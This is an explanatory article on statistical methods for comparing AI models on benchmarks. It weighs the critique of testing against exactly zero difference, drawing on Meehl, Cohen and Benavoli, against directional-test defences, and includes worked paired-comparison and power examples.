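# Are significance tests against exactly zero difference meaningful for comparing AI models?

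## How two models are compared on a benchmark, and what a p-value says

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, contains 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, according to the research group Epoch AI. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it gets right.

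When two models have different scores, a significance test is the usual way to check whether luck could explain the gap. The evaluator calculates how surprising the gap would be if the two models were exactly equally good, and calls it "statistically significant" if it would be surprising enough. Statisticians have debated the value of this calculation for decades, and the debate now extends to AI evaluation. Many AI researchers skip the calculation. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for such comparisons, criticizes the field for largely treating scores as exact measurements and reporting them without error bars, although a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions could often be due to chance.

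### What a score estimates

A benchmark score is useful mainly for what it suggests about other questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this by assuming that the benchmark's questions are a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. The model's *true score* is its average over that whole population. The observed score estimates the true score, and a different sample of equally suitable questions would have produced a somewhat different estimate.

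The assumption of random sampling is an idealisation, since benchmark makers rarely draw their questions at random. It also makes the true score the evaluator's target, rather than accuracy on the fixed questions alone. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, call performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions, which corresponds to the true score, "generalized accuracy". NIST notes in its announcement of the report, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty about which questions were sampled. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions cases where only the fixed questions matter,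 such as a driving test with a published question list or a famous open problem. For most benchmarks, Wang argues, the underlying ability is what matters, and the true score is therefore the right target.

Luck also enters through the answers. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller therefore writes the score on question *i* as

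s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average score the model would get on that question over endlessly many attempts, and ε_i is the random error of this particular attempt. If a model solves a question 70% of the time, x_i is 0.7, and a single attempt has an error of +0.3 when the answer is right and −0.7 when it is wrong.

The variance of the scores (the average squared distance from their mean) is the sum of two parts. Wang calls the part from differences between questions data noise and the part from randomness in the answers prediction noise. Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the prediction noise. Miller works out a case with right-or-wrong answers in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per question instead of one cut the total variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

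The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimated score or difference. For a single model on *n* questions it is

SE = sqrt(Var(s) / n)

and with right-or-wrong scores this becomes sqrt(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share of right answers. A model that gets 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points. Halving that takes four times as many questions. The formula requires the questions to be independent of one another; when several of them share a passage or a template, the standard error needs a correction for clustered questions, and it can grow a good deal.

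### From two scores to one difference

Comparing two models, A and B, means estimating their *true difference* δ, which is A's true score minus B's true score, in percentage points. The natural estimate of δ is the difference between their observed scores. Its standard error depends on whether the evaluator uses the fact that both models answered the same questions.

An evaluator who has only the two published scores can combine their standard errors as sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B²). This calculation is valid, but it ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Wang illustrates why this matters with exams. If A scored 50% on this year's exam and B scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, easier questions can't explain the 10-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that B is better.

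A *paired comparison* puts this into the arithmetic. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on every question and works with the resulting list of differences. Miller's formula for the standard error is then

SE = sqrt(Var(s_A − s_B) / n)

The gain comes from an identity about variances:

Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. A sample that happens to contain many hard questions then lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them roughly unchanged. Pairing cannot remove the randomness in the individual answers, because A's luck on a question is independent of B's.

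Between current models the overlap is considerable. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, puts the correlation between frontier models' question scores at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular benchmarks. If two models' scores are equally variable, a correlation of *r* reduces the variance of the difference by the fraction *r*, so pairing removes between 30% and 70% of it at no cost. (Miller illustrates the saving with a correlation of 0.5 and arrives at a third; the formula gives a half.)

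Wang estimates that two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must be 11 points apart for an unpaired analysis to find a significant difference. A paired analysis needs a gap of 8 points, and a paired analysis that also averages over many attempts needs between 2 and 4.

### A worked example: the small benchmark

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions once, and every answer is either right or wrong. Only A is right on 120 questions, only B is right on 90, and the two are both right or both wrong on each of the other 790.

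Give each question a value of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is (120 − 90)/1,000 = 0.030, so A leads by 3.0 points. The average of their squares is (120 + 90)/1,000 = 0.210, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a changed model has deteriorated, derives the same two expressions for the general case: the mean difference is the probability that only the first model is right minus the probability that only the second is, and the mean squared difference is the sum of those probabilities. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

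Var(s_A − s_B) = 0.210 − 0.030² = 0.2091

SE = sqrt(0.2091 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 points

None of this depends on how the 790 questions divide between "both right" and "both wrong", but an unpaired analysis does. Suppose both models are right on 580 of them. Then A scores 70.0% and B scores 67.0%, and the correlation between their question scores is about 0.5. The two analyses give the following results.

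| | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference (points) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| Difference divided by standard error (z) | 2.07 | 1.44 |
| p-value | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| 95% confidence interval (points) | 0.2 to 5.8 | −1.1 to 7.1 |

The unpaired analysis would need roughly twice as many questions to be as precise as the paired one. The paired standard error matches the 1.45-point standard error of A's 70% score. After comparing more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang suggests as a rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of a single model's score.

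### The exact null and the p-value

The last two rows of the table refer to the *exact null*, the hypothesis that the true difference is exactly zero (δ = 0). The *p-value* is the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one found, in either direction, if the exact null were true.

To get the p-value, the evaluator first divides the observed difference by its standard error. In the small benchmark this gives z = 2.07, the number of standard errors between the gap and zero. With more than about a hundred questions, chance errors in the average closely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and a normal quantity falls at least 2.07 standard errors from its centre 3.8% of the time, so p = 0.038. If A and B had equal true scores and were run repeatedly on fresh samples of 1,000 questions, about 38 in every 1,000 runs would show a gap of 3.0 points or more, and B would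 be ahead in about half of those.

The evaluator rejects the exact null when the p-value is below the *significance level*. The evaluator has to choose this level before seeing the data, and by convention it is 0.05. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) explains that it is the highest false positive rate the evaluator will accept, meaning how often the test rejects the exact null when it is true. At 0.05, the evaluator of the small benchmark rejects the exact null.

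For right-or-wrong scores, many evaluators use a variant called McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the models disagree. Under the exact null, each of the 210 disagreements in the small benchmark is equally likely to favour A or B, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 120 to 90. Williams's version includes a small correction for counts being whole numbers and gives p = 0.045. Without the correction, p is again 0.038.

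*DRBENCHER* (2026) is a benchmark on which AI agents must identify an entity, look up its properties and calculate with them. The paper reports McNemar's tests on 268 questions for every pair of models it covers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 10.6%, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. Gemini Flash scored 18.4%, and its difference from Claude Opus 4.6 had a p-value of 0.243, which the paper describes as not statistically significant.

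A p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small value can arise because the exact null is false or because another assumption in the model of the data is false. For example, the questions may not have been independent, or the evaluator may have tried several benchmarks and shown only the one with an impressive gap.

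### The confidence interval and its link to the test

A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For a difference between two models, the standard 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the small benchmark, that is 3.0 ± 2.8, or 0.2 to 5.8 points. The 95% describes how often the method works over many uses. Any single interval either contains the true difference or does not, and Greenland and colleagues list the belief that it has a 95% chance of doing so among the common mistakes.

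The interval and the test are two forms of the same calculation. Zero is only one of the values an evaluator could test. One could equally test the hypothesis that the true difference is 1 point, by asking how far the observed 3.0 lies from 1 in standard errors, and so on for every other value. For the small benchmark:

| Hypothesised true difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
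| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.038 |

The 95% confidence interval contains exactly the differences that the matching test would not reject at the 0.05 level. At its ends, 0.2 and 5.8, the p-value equals 0.05. So the interval excludes zero exactly when the p-value for zero difference is below 0.05, provided that both calculations use the same standard error. McNemar's test uses a slightly different one, so the two can disagree in borderline cases. The table also shows that the data are as incompatible with a 6-point lead for A as with no lead, which a reader could not tell from p = 0.038 alone.

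### What p = 0.038 does not mean

A p-value of 0.038 does not mean there is a 3.8% probability that the models are equal, because the calculation already assumes that they are. Suppose B is the same model as A, entered a second time under another name. The true difference is zero, but the answers vary from run to run, so about 38 in every 1,000 comparisons would still give a p-value of 0.038 or less. Even in those comparisons, the probability that the models are equal is 100%. Calculating the probability of equality also requires an estimate of how plausible equality was beforehand, which the p-value does not provide. Misreading p-values this way is common, even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies.

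The p-value of 0.038 also does not measure the size of the gap. Wasserstein and Lazar point out in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the measurement is precise enough. If A and B disagreed at the same rate on a benchmark of 100,000 questions as they do on the small one, a gap of 0.3 points, a tenth of the size, would also give p = 0.038.

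A smaller gap can be statistically significant when a larger one is not, if it is measured on more questions. In an example Miller invents, a model called Galleon leads another called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, but trails it by 3.1 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The MATH gap is significant, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points in Galleon's favour. The HumanEval interval includes zero, running from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 in Galleon's. Dreadnought may well be better at programming. A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that the models are equal, because a test with only 164 problems has low power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference of moderate size.

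Evaluators disagree about whether a difference of exactly zero should be singled out for testing. Critics argue that two different models almost never have exactly equal true scores, so rejecting the exact null provides little information. They want evaluators to report the interval and the probabilities of the hypotheses people care about. Defenders respond that the test still guards against mistaking noise for progress.

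## The case against testing for exactly zero difference

The objection that the exact null is always false is much older than AI evaluation. In 1938 the statistician Joseph Berkson observed that the chi-square test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from a theoretical pattern, tended to give small p-values when his samples were large. He predicted that if someone fitted a normal curve to some 200,000 real measurements of any physical quantity, the test would reject the curve, because no real quantity follows it perfectly and a sample that large would reveal even a slight misfit. *Everything Is Correlated*, an online anthology of writing on the problem, reprints the passage.

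This troubled Berkson. Statisticians agree that a large sample is better than a small one, but if they already know how the test will turn out on a large sample, there seems to be no use in running it on a small one. Berkson added that the large test "is no test at all", because its result is known in advance.

Berkson's example was the fit of a curve, but other statisticians soon made the same point about other hypotheses. I. J. Good remarked in 1950 that nobody needs to throw a die to learn whether it is perfectly symmetrical, since no die could be. Hodges and Lehmann wrote in 1954 that a researcher who tests whether two populations have the same sex ratio does not believe the ratios could be identical, and would want to reject equality only if the ratios differed enough to matter.

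### Why psychologists came to expect a difference everywhere

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) argued that two groups are so unlikely to have exactly the same average on a trait because every influence on the trait would need the same average in both groups, or the differences would have to cancel out exactly. One of his examples pairs two seemingly unrelated things, how fast schoolchildren name colours and their fathers' religion. Religion is correlated with social class, which is correlated with vocabulary and the wish to please a teacher.

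Meehl also had data from a survey of more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, which he was analysing with his colleague David Lykken. The questionnaires covered 45 variables, such as birth order, college choice and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the possible pairs had a statistically significant association. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) reported that when the answers from the same survey were grouped into 15 broader variables, all 105 pairs were significantly associated. He called this background of real but uninteresting associations the "crud factor", and stressed that they were not due to chance.

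Meehl worried mainly about how this affects the testing of theories. Many psychological theories predict only that one group will score higher than another. If some difference always exists, a worthless theory will get the direction right about half the time. A sufficiently precise study will then confirm it with a significant result, so improving the study makes the theory easier to confirm. In physics, where a theory usually predicts a specific number, better measurement makes the theory harder to confirm. In 1990 Meehl calculated that with 37 people in each group, an ordinary sample size, and a typical correlation of 0.30 between any two variables, a theory drawn at random has about a one in three chance of a significant result in its favour, rather than the one in twenty that readers would expect.

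The statistician Andrew Gelman returned to Meehl's argument in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026). In his view, researchers who reject such a null learn only that they have enough data to estimate a bigger model.

The best-known short versions of the argument date from the 1990s. Tukey (1991), in *The Philosophy of Multiple Comparisons*, wrote that it is foolish to ask whether the effects of A and B are different, because "They are always different—for some decimal place." The psychologist Jacob Cohen quoted that line in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* (1994), where he used the name "nil hypothesis" for a null hypothesis of exactly zero. He held that it could be true only inside a computer simulation, and that even there a stray electron might make it false. He asked, if it is always false, "what's the big deal about rejecting it?"

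Cohen also passed on an awkward consequence that the psychologist Frank Schmidt had pointed out. If the nil hypothesis is never true, nobody can reject it wrongly, so the rate of false positives is 0% and not the advertised 5%. Researchers who adjust their significance level because they are running many tests are then protecting themselves against an error they cannot make, and they miss more real effects as a result. (They can still get the direction wrong, which is a different error.)

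Meehl conceded that his reasoning was less convincing, though still strong, for experiments in which researchers assign people to groups at random. Cohen accepted that the test might be valid for such experiments, and for subjects like clairvoyance, where any departure from chance would be remarkable.

### The argument applied to two AI models

For a comparison of AI models, the argument runs as follows:

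1. Two models with different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) have different chances of success on at least some questions.
2. Averaged over all the questions that a benchmark represents, these differences almost never cancel exactly.
3. Evaluators therefore know that the exact null is false before they run the test.
4. So a rejection shows mainly that the benchmark had enough questions.

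There is reason to believe that the chances differ because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and almost any change to its weights shifts those probabilities a little. The answers themselves are weaker evidence. A and B disagree on 21% of the questions in the small benchmark, but two runs of the same model also disagree on some questions. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, as in Miller's example, two runs will disagree on a third of them. It is least certain that the chances differ when models always choose the most probable word, since a slight shift in the probabilities may then leave every answer unchanged.

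The step about cancelling applies Meehl's reasoning to a new setting. Suppose A's chance of success is 2 points higher than B's on every algebra question and 1 point lower on every geometry question, and the benchmark represents only these two subjects. The true difference is zero only if algebra makes up exactly a third of the questions. If it makes up 33%, B leads by 0.01 points. Nothing in how developers train models or write questions pushes algebra's share towards exactly a third. This reasoning fails if something makes the two models behave identically, for example if they are the same model under two names.

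Models from different companies are much like the groups in Meehl's survey, because they differ in size, training data and training method. A developer who trains two copies of a model that differ in one setting is closer to running a true experiment. Meehl expected a difference in experiments too, but a considerably smaller one on average.

More important here, Meehl said in 1990 that most of his argument did not apply to "purely technological generalizations", such as whether a sign on a psychological test predicts suicide risk. Whether A outscores B is a question of this sort, since an evaluator needs no theory to ask it. But the worry about confirming worthless theories does apply when someone explains the lead, for example by crediting A's new training method. With a huge benchmark, a developer who makes an arbitrary change to a model has about an even chance of finding a significant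 "improvement". The improvement would be real, though possibly tiny, and the developer's explanation for it could be entirely wrong.

An evaluator who knows that the exact null is false also doesn't know how large the true difference is. It could be 3 points or 0.001 points. At A and B's rate of disagreement, an evaluator would need more than 16 billion questions to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.001 points. On any benchmark anyone is likely to build, two models that close would produce practically the same p-values as two exactly equal ones. So whether a rejection shows little more than the size of the benchmark depends on how large the gaps are and how many questions the evaluator has.

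### How the number of questions affects the result

Write *d* for the observed difference, σ for the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences (the square root of their variance), and *n* for the number of questions. The z value from the previous section is then

z = d / SE = d × sqrt(n) / σ

If *d* and σ stay the same, using four times as many questions doubles z, and using a hundred times as many multiplies it by ten. As the benchmark grows, *d* tends to get closer to the true difference δ. So unless δ is exactly zero, z keeps growing and the p-value shrinks towards zero.

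The same relation gives the number of questions a test needs. Let *D* be the share of questions on which exactly one of the models is right, and write δ as a proportion, so that 3 points is 0.03. For a power of 80% at the 5% significance level,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 is the value that z has to exceed for a significant result. Adding 0.84 puts the expected z far enough above that line for 80% of samples to clear it. With *D* at 21%, as in the small benchmark, the results are:

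| True difference (points) | Power with 1,000 questions | Power with 100,000 questions | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | nearly 100% | 1,800 |
| 1 | 11% | nearly 100% | 16,500 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 11% | 1.65 million |

Detecting a gap a tenth of the size takes about a hundred times as many questions. Critics are right that a test with enough data will reject any exact null that is false, but evaluators often have far less data than that. With 2,500 questions, the size of Humanity's Last Exam, the test would detect a true difference of 1 point only 19% of the time at this rate of disagreement.

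A significant result on a small benchmark gives some information about the size of the difference. With 1,000 questions, a true difference of 3 points is about eleven times as likely to produce a significant result as one of 0.1 points. Cohen's objection, that rejecting a null hypothesis is no big deal if it is always false, is strongest when the benchmark is very large or when a developer can keep adding questions until the result is significant.

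On small benchmarks, by contrast, the problem is that the differences that reach significance tend to be exaggerated, a point Cohen also took from Schmidt. With 1,000 questions, the observed gap between A and B must be at least 2.8 points to be significant. If A's true lead is 1 point, every significant result in A's favour will show a lead at least 2.8 times the true one.

### The same p-value from a large benchmark

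As noted in the previous section, a 0.3-point gap on 100,000 questions can have the same p-value as the 3-point gap on the small benchmark. Suppose only model A is right on 10,650 of those questions and only model B is right on 10,350.

| | Small benchmark | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Only A right | 120 | 10,650 |
| Only B right | 90 | 10,350 |
| Observed difference (points) | 3.0 | 0.3 |
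| Standard error (points) | 1.45 | 0.145 |
| z | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| p-value | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 95% confidence interval (points) | 0.2 to 5.8 | 0.02 to 0.58 |

Suppose a company uses B and would switch to A for a gain of at least 1 point. On the small benchmark, A's lead could be 5 points or almost nothing, so the company has reason to look further. It has reason to stay with B after seeing the large benchmark, where the whole interval lies below 1 point. A company that handles a million requests a day might still prefer A, because 0.3 points would mean about 3,000 more correct answers daily. The decision depends on the size of the gap and what it is worth to the company, and a reader can't work out either from p = 0.038.

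This argument would hold even if models were often exactly equal in performance. An evaluator can avoid the confusion by reporting the interval next to the p-value, so the example is a stronger reason not to report the p-value alone than not to calculate it.

### The argument reaches machine learning

Machine learning researchers adopted significance tests to make their comparisons more rigorous. An influential guide, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), recommended particular tests for comparing classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Two years later, Demšar questioned the practice in a workshop paper, *On the Appropriateness of Statistical Tests in Machine Learning*. Demšar and three other researchers then called for the field to abandon these tests in *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016). It cites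 the workshop paper for the view that significance testing had "proved inadequate for many reasons".

They restate the older argument for their own field: no two classifiers have perfectly equal accuracy, so a researcher with enough data can always reject the null. They illustrate this by comparing two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, on 54 data sets. For each data set they use cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts, then training on nine and testing on the tenth until each part has served as the test. Ten rounds of this with different splits give 100 differences in accuracy. On a hepatitis data set, the p-value was 0.077 with a subset of these differences and 0.048 with all 100, so the result became significant even though every difference was within 1 percentage point of zero.

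The example illustrates the argument imperfectly, because splitting the same data again does not provide new data. Benavoli and colleagues use a version of the test that accounts for this, in which the squared standard error after *n* results is σ² × (1/n + 1/9). More rounds shrink 1/n but not 1/9, so the standard error never falls below σ/3. Rejection is therefore not guaranteed without more patients, however many rounds the researcher runs. An evaluator who runs language models A and B repeatedly on the same 1,000 questions faces the same limit, because repetition reduces only the prediction noise.

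The paper has several further complaints about significance testing, and three of them would stand even if the exact null were sometimes true.

**A significance test doesn't give the probability of any hypothesis.** Benavoli and colleagues quote a published claim that one method outperforms others "at the 90% confidence level", which readers will naturally take to mean a 90% probability that the method is better. Cohen uses a medical example to show how much the confidence level and that probability can differ. Suppose 2% of adults have schizophrenia, and a screening test detects 95% of cases but is also positive for 3% of people without the illness. A positive result is "significant" evidence against the hypothesis that a person is healthy, because it would occur only 3% of the time if the person were healthy. Yet of 1,000 adults, about 50 will test positive, and about 30 of those will be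 healthy.

Cohen's example works because the null hypothesis, that the person is healthy, is true of 98% of people, so it fits poorly with the claim that the exact null is always false. If A and B are certain to differ, the probability that they are equal is zero both before and after the test, and evaluators don't need to calculate it. The complaint must therefore be about other hypotheses, such as the ones Benavoli and colleagues name, that A is better than B or that A is better by more than 1 point. A p-value of 0.038 doesn't give the probability of either. Benavoli and colleagues calculate these probabilities with Bayesian methods, which require a prior.

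**An evaluator learns nothing from a non-significant result.** The difference between naive Bayes and AODE was not significant on 35 of the 54 data sets. Two of those, on hearing disorders and breast cancer, had nearly the same p-values (0.622 and 0.598), although the differences in accuracy were much more scattered on the breast cancer data. When the researchers extended the comparison to five classifiers, 341 of 540 tests were not significant. A researcher can't treat those as ties, because if the difference between two classifiers is never exactly zero, as the critics argue, a non-significant result can only mean that there was too little data.

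An evaluator can still learn something from a result that isn't significant. Suppose the 210 disagreements in the small benchmark had split evenly, 105 to 105, and the 21,000 in the large one had split 10,500 to 10,500. Both p-values would be 1, but the confidence interval would extend 2.8 points either side of zero on the small benchmark and only 0.28 on the large one. From the interval on the large benchmark, the evaluator would learn that any gap is probably small. Someone who saw only "not significant" would miss this.

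**The threshold is arbitrary.** Small changes in the data can move a result across the conventional 0.05 level. If B had also solved two of the 120 questions that only A solved in the small benchmark, A's lead would have been 2.8 points instead of 3.0, and the p-value would have risen from 0.038 to 0.052. Benavoli and colleagues go further and call the significance level meaningless. It does have a meaning, as a limit on the rate of false positives. But if the exact null is never true, as they believe, false positives never occur and the limit serves no purpose.

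Anyone who has to make a decision still needs a threshold after replacing the p-value. For automatic decisions, Benavoli and colleagues suggest declaring one classifier better when the probability exceeds 0.95. Unlike a p-value threshold, this figure can be derived from a stated assumption, that a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as making none, and a researcher who assumes a different ratio can choose another figure. William Gosset, the brewery statistician who developed the t-test, similarly wrote in 1904 that the odds to demand depend partly on the "importance of the issues at stake".

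Some people in the field accept the argument. Williams follows Benavoli and colleagues in recommending Bayesian comparisons over significance tests. Others have rarely encountered it. Jessica Hullman, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, wrote in a 2022 blog post that many of her colleagues and students assume without question that scientists analyse data with significance tests. She tells them that there is always some effect and the question is how big, but she rarely feels she has persuaded them. She notes that machine learning researchers who worry about comparing bare scores tend to propose significance testing as the solution.

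## The case for keeping the test

An evaluator who is sure that two models differ still doesn't know which is better, and the worse model can score higher in an evaluation. Defenders of significance testing argue that it limits how often evaluators conclude that the worse model is better. They treat the null hypothesis of exactly zero difference as a reference point for the calculation, which nobody has to believe.

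### Testing which model is better

In textbooks, the evaluator running a two-sided test either rejects the exact null or does not. Taken literally, a rejection shows only that the models differ. The psychologist Henry Kaiser objected in 1960 that finding a significant effect without being able to tell its direction "seems a sterile way to do business" (quoted in McDaid, Kutalik and Rousson, 2017, *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter*). Kaiser's alternative lets the evaluator conclude that A is better, that B is better, or that the direction is unsettled.

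The evaluator runs two one-sided tests on the same data, each at half the significance level, using the same arithmetic as the ordinary test. At the usual 0.05 level, a z value above 1.96 means that A is better, a value below −1.96 means that B is better, and anything in between is inconclusive. In the small benchmark, z is 2.07, so the evaluator concludes that A is better.

A wrong-sign error occurs when the evaluator picks A although B is better, or the reverse. Suppose B is slightly better, so that δ is a little below zero. Over repeated samples of questions, z then varies around δ/SE, which is also below zero, and the evaluator wrongly picks A only when z exceeds 1.96. The probability of this is

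P(z > 1.96) = 1 − Φ(1.96 − δ/SE)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. At δ = 0 the formula gives 2.5%, and for any δ below zero it gives less. The same holds with the models swapped. Since only one of the two directions can be wrong, the rate of wrong-sign errors is at most 2.5%, half the significance level. Cohen's point that nobody can wrongly reject a null that is always false therefore leaves the test with a purpose, because evaluators can still get the direction wrong.

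Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, proposed a less strict cut-off than Kaiser's. Kaiser halves the significance level because a conclusion in either direction would be a mistake if the models were exactly equal. If exact equality is impossible, as the critics believe, only one direction can be wrong and the halving is unnecessary. The evaluator can then lower the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.645 and still keep wrong-sign errors to at most 5%. In the variant of the small benchmark where A led by 2.8 points and p was 0.052, an evaluator following Kaiser would leave the direction open, while one following Jones and Tukey would conclude that A is better.

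An evaluator who allows that A and B might be equal can also use such a result. McDaid and colleagues show that a z value between 1.645 and 1.96 supports the weaker conclusion that A is at least as good as B, with the overall error rate still at 5%. They estimate that this typically reduces the required sample size by 20%. To detect a true difference of 3 points with 80% power, the evaluator would need about 1,400 questions instead of 1,800.

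### What the error limit covers

The 2.5% limit applies to all the comparisons an evaluator runs, including those that end without a conclusion. Among the comparisons that do produce a conclusion, the share of wrong ones can be much higher. With 1,000 questions and A and B's rate of disagreement, Kaiser's procedure gives these results:

| A's true lead (points) | Evaluator picks A | Evaluator picks B | Unsettled | Share of picks that are wrong |
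|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 2.1% | 95% | 42% |
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.4% | 89% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | under 0.01% | 45% | under 0.01% |

When the true lead is 0.1 points, a significant result is hardly a better guide to direction than a coin toss. This is the main weakness of the directional reading, which Gelman rejects for a related reason in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023). Gelman accepts that people use tests this way, but thinks it is wrong to conclude from a p-value below 0.05 alone that the direction is known, having seen too many published cases where that was unjustified.

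In *Three-Decision Methods*, a review of the directional approach, Rice and Krakauer (2023) give a way to judge when the test is worth running. They assign a loss of 1 to a wrong-sign error and a loss of α/2 to reaching no conclusion, where α is the significance level. At α = 0.05, a wrong-sign error is therefore 40 times as bad as no conclusion. An evaluator who ignored the data and never reached a conclusion would always incur a loss of 0.025. Rice and Krakauer call a test "futile" if its average loss is higher than that, which happens when its power is below 12%.

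By this standard, the test on the small benchmark is futile if the true lead is 1 point. The evaluator picks the wrong model as better 0.4% of the time and reaches no conclusion 89% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.026, compared with 0.025 for never deciding. At 80% power, the average loss falls to 0.005. The directional reading therefore gives a reason for the conventional 80% target, and the defence of the test depends heavily on the number of questions.

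### Small benchmarks and the risk of reading noise as progress

Most evaluators don't work with benchmarks like the one in the critics' example, which is so large that every trivial difference is significant. Suppose a developer makes a change that has no effect on a model's true score, and the old and new versions disagree on 21% of 1,000 questions. Their measured scores will still differ by at least 1 point, in one direction or the other, about half the time. A developer who tries ten such changes can expect two or three to look like improvements of a point or more, but each has only a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement.

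Ronald Fisher, the statistician who popularised the 0.05 level, used the test as this kind of filter in agricultural research. Gelman quotes a 1929 passage in which Fisher wrote of the researcher that the test "only tells him what to ignore", meaning experiments without significant results. Fisher thought researchers could claim to have demonstrated something only after learning how to design an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result, so one significant result was not enough.

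Experiments in language processing research often had too little statistical power to detect real differences reliably. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) observed that the field had largely ignored power, which made it harder to tell real improvements from noise and made exaggerated findings more likely.

An evaluator can plan for enough power with a formula from Miller, which extends the one in the previous section to repeated attempts. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, the number of questions is

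n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' average scores on a question. σ_A² is the average variance due to A's prediction noise in a single attempt, and K_A is the number of attempts A makes at each question. σ_B² and K_B are the same quantities for B.

Miller's example assumes a true difference of 3 points, ω² of 1/9 and no randomness in the answers. The formula then gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. But the 1/9 comes from the same error about a correlation of 0.5 mentioned earlier. The correct value under Miller's assumptions is 1/12, which gives 727 questions.

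The assumption of no randomness matters more. It holds if the evaluator scores the probability a model gives to the right answer, but not if the evaluator grades one attempt at each question. If the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, grading single attempts would raise the number of questions needed from 727 to about 3,600, and grading ten attempts per question would lower it to about 1,000. So Miller's suggested minimum is enough to detect a 3-point difference only if evaluators remove most of this randomness.

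### How many leaderboard gaps pass a stricter check

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the same planning calculation to gaps that public leaderboards already display. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculates N*, the number of questions that would give 80% power if the true difference were equal to the observed one, and compares it with the actual number N:

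q = N / N*

The gap counts as resolved if this "resolution ratio", q, is at least 1. Since N* equals (2.80 × σ/d)², where *d* is the observed difference and σ is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences, q equals z²/2.80². A gap is therefore resolved exactly when |z| is at least 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005.

On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, Kotawala compared five models on four benchmarks. That made 40 comparisons, of which 11 were unresolved:

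| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Kotawala also examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions across 14 subject categories. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were unresolved, and more are unresolved if the calculation allows for related questions. In a smaller check of newer models on 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions, a 2.8-point gap between Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 was also unresolved.

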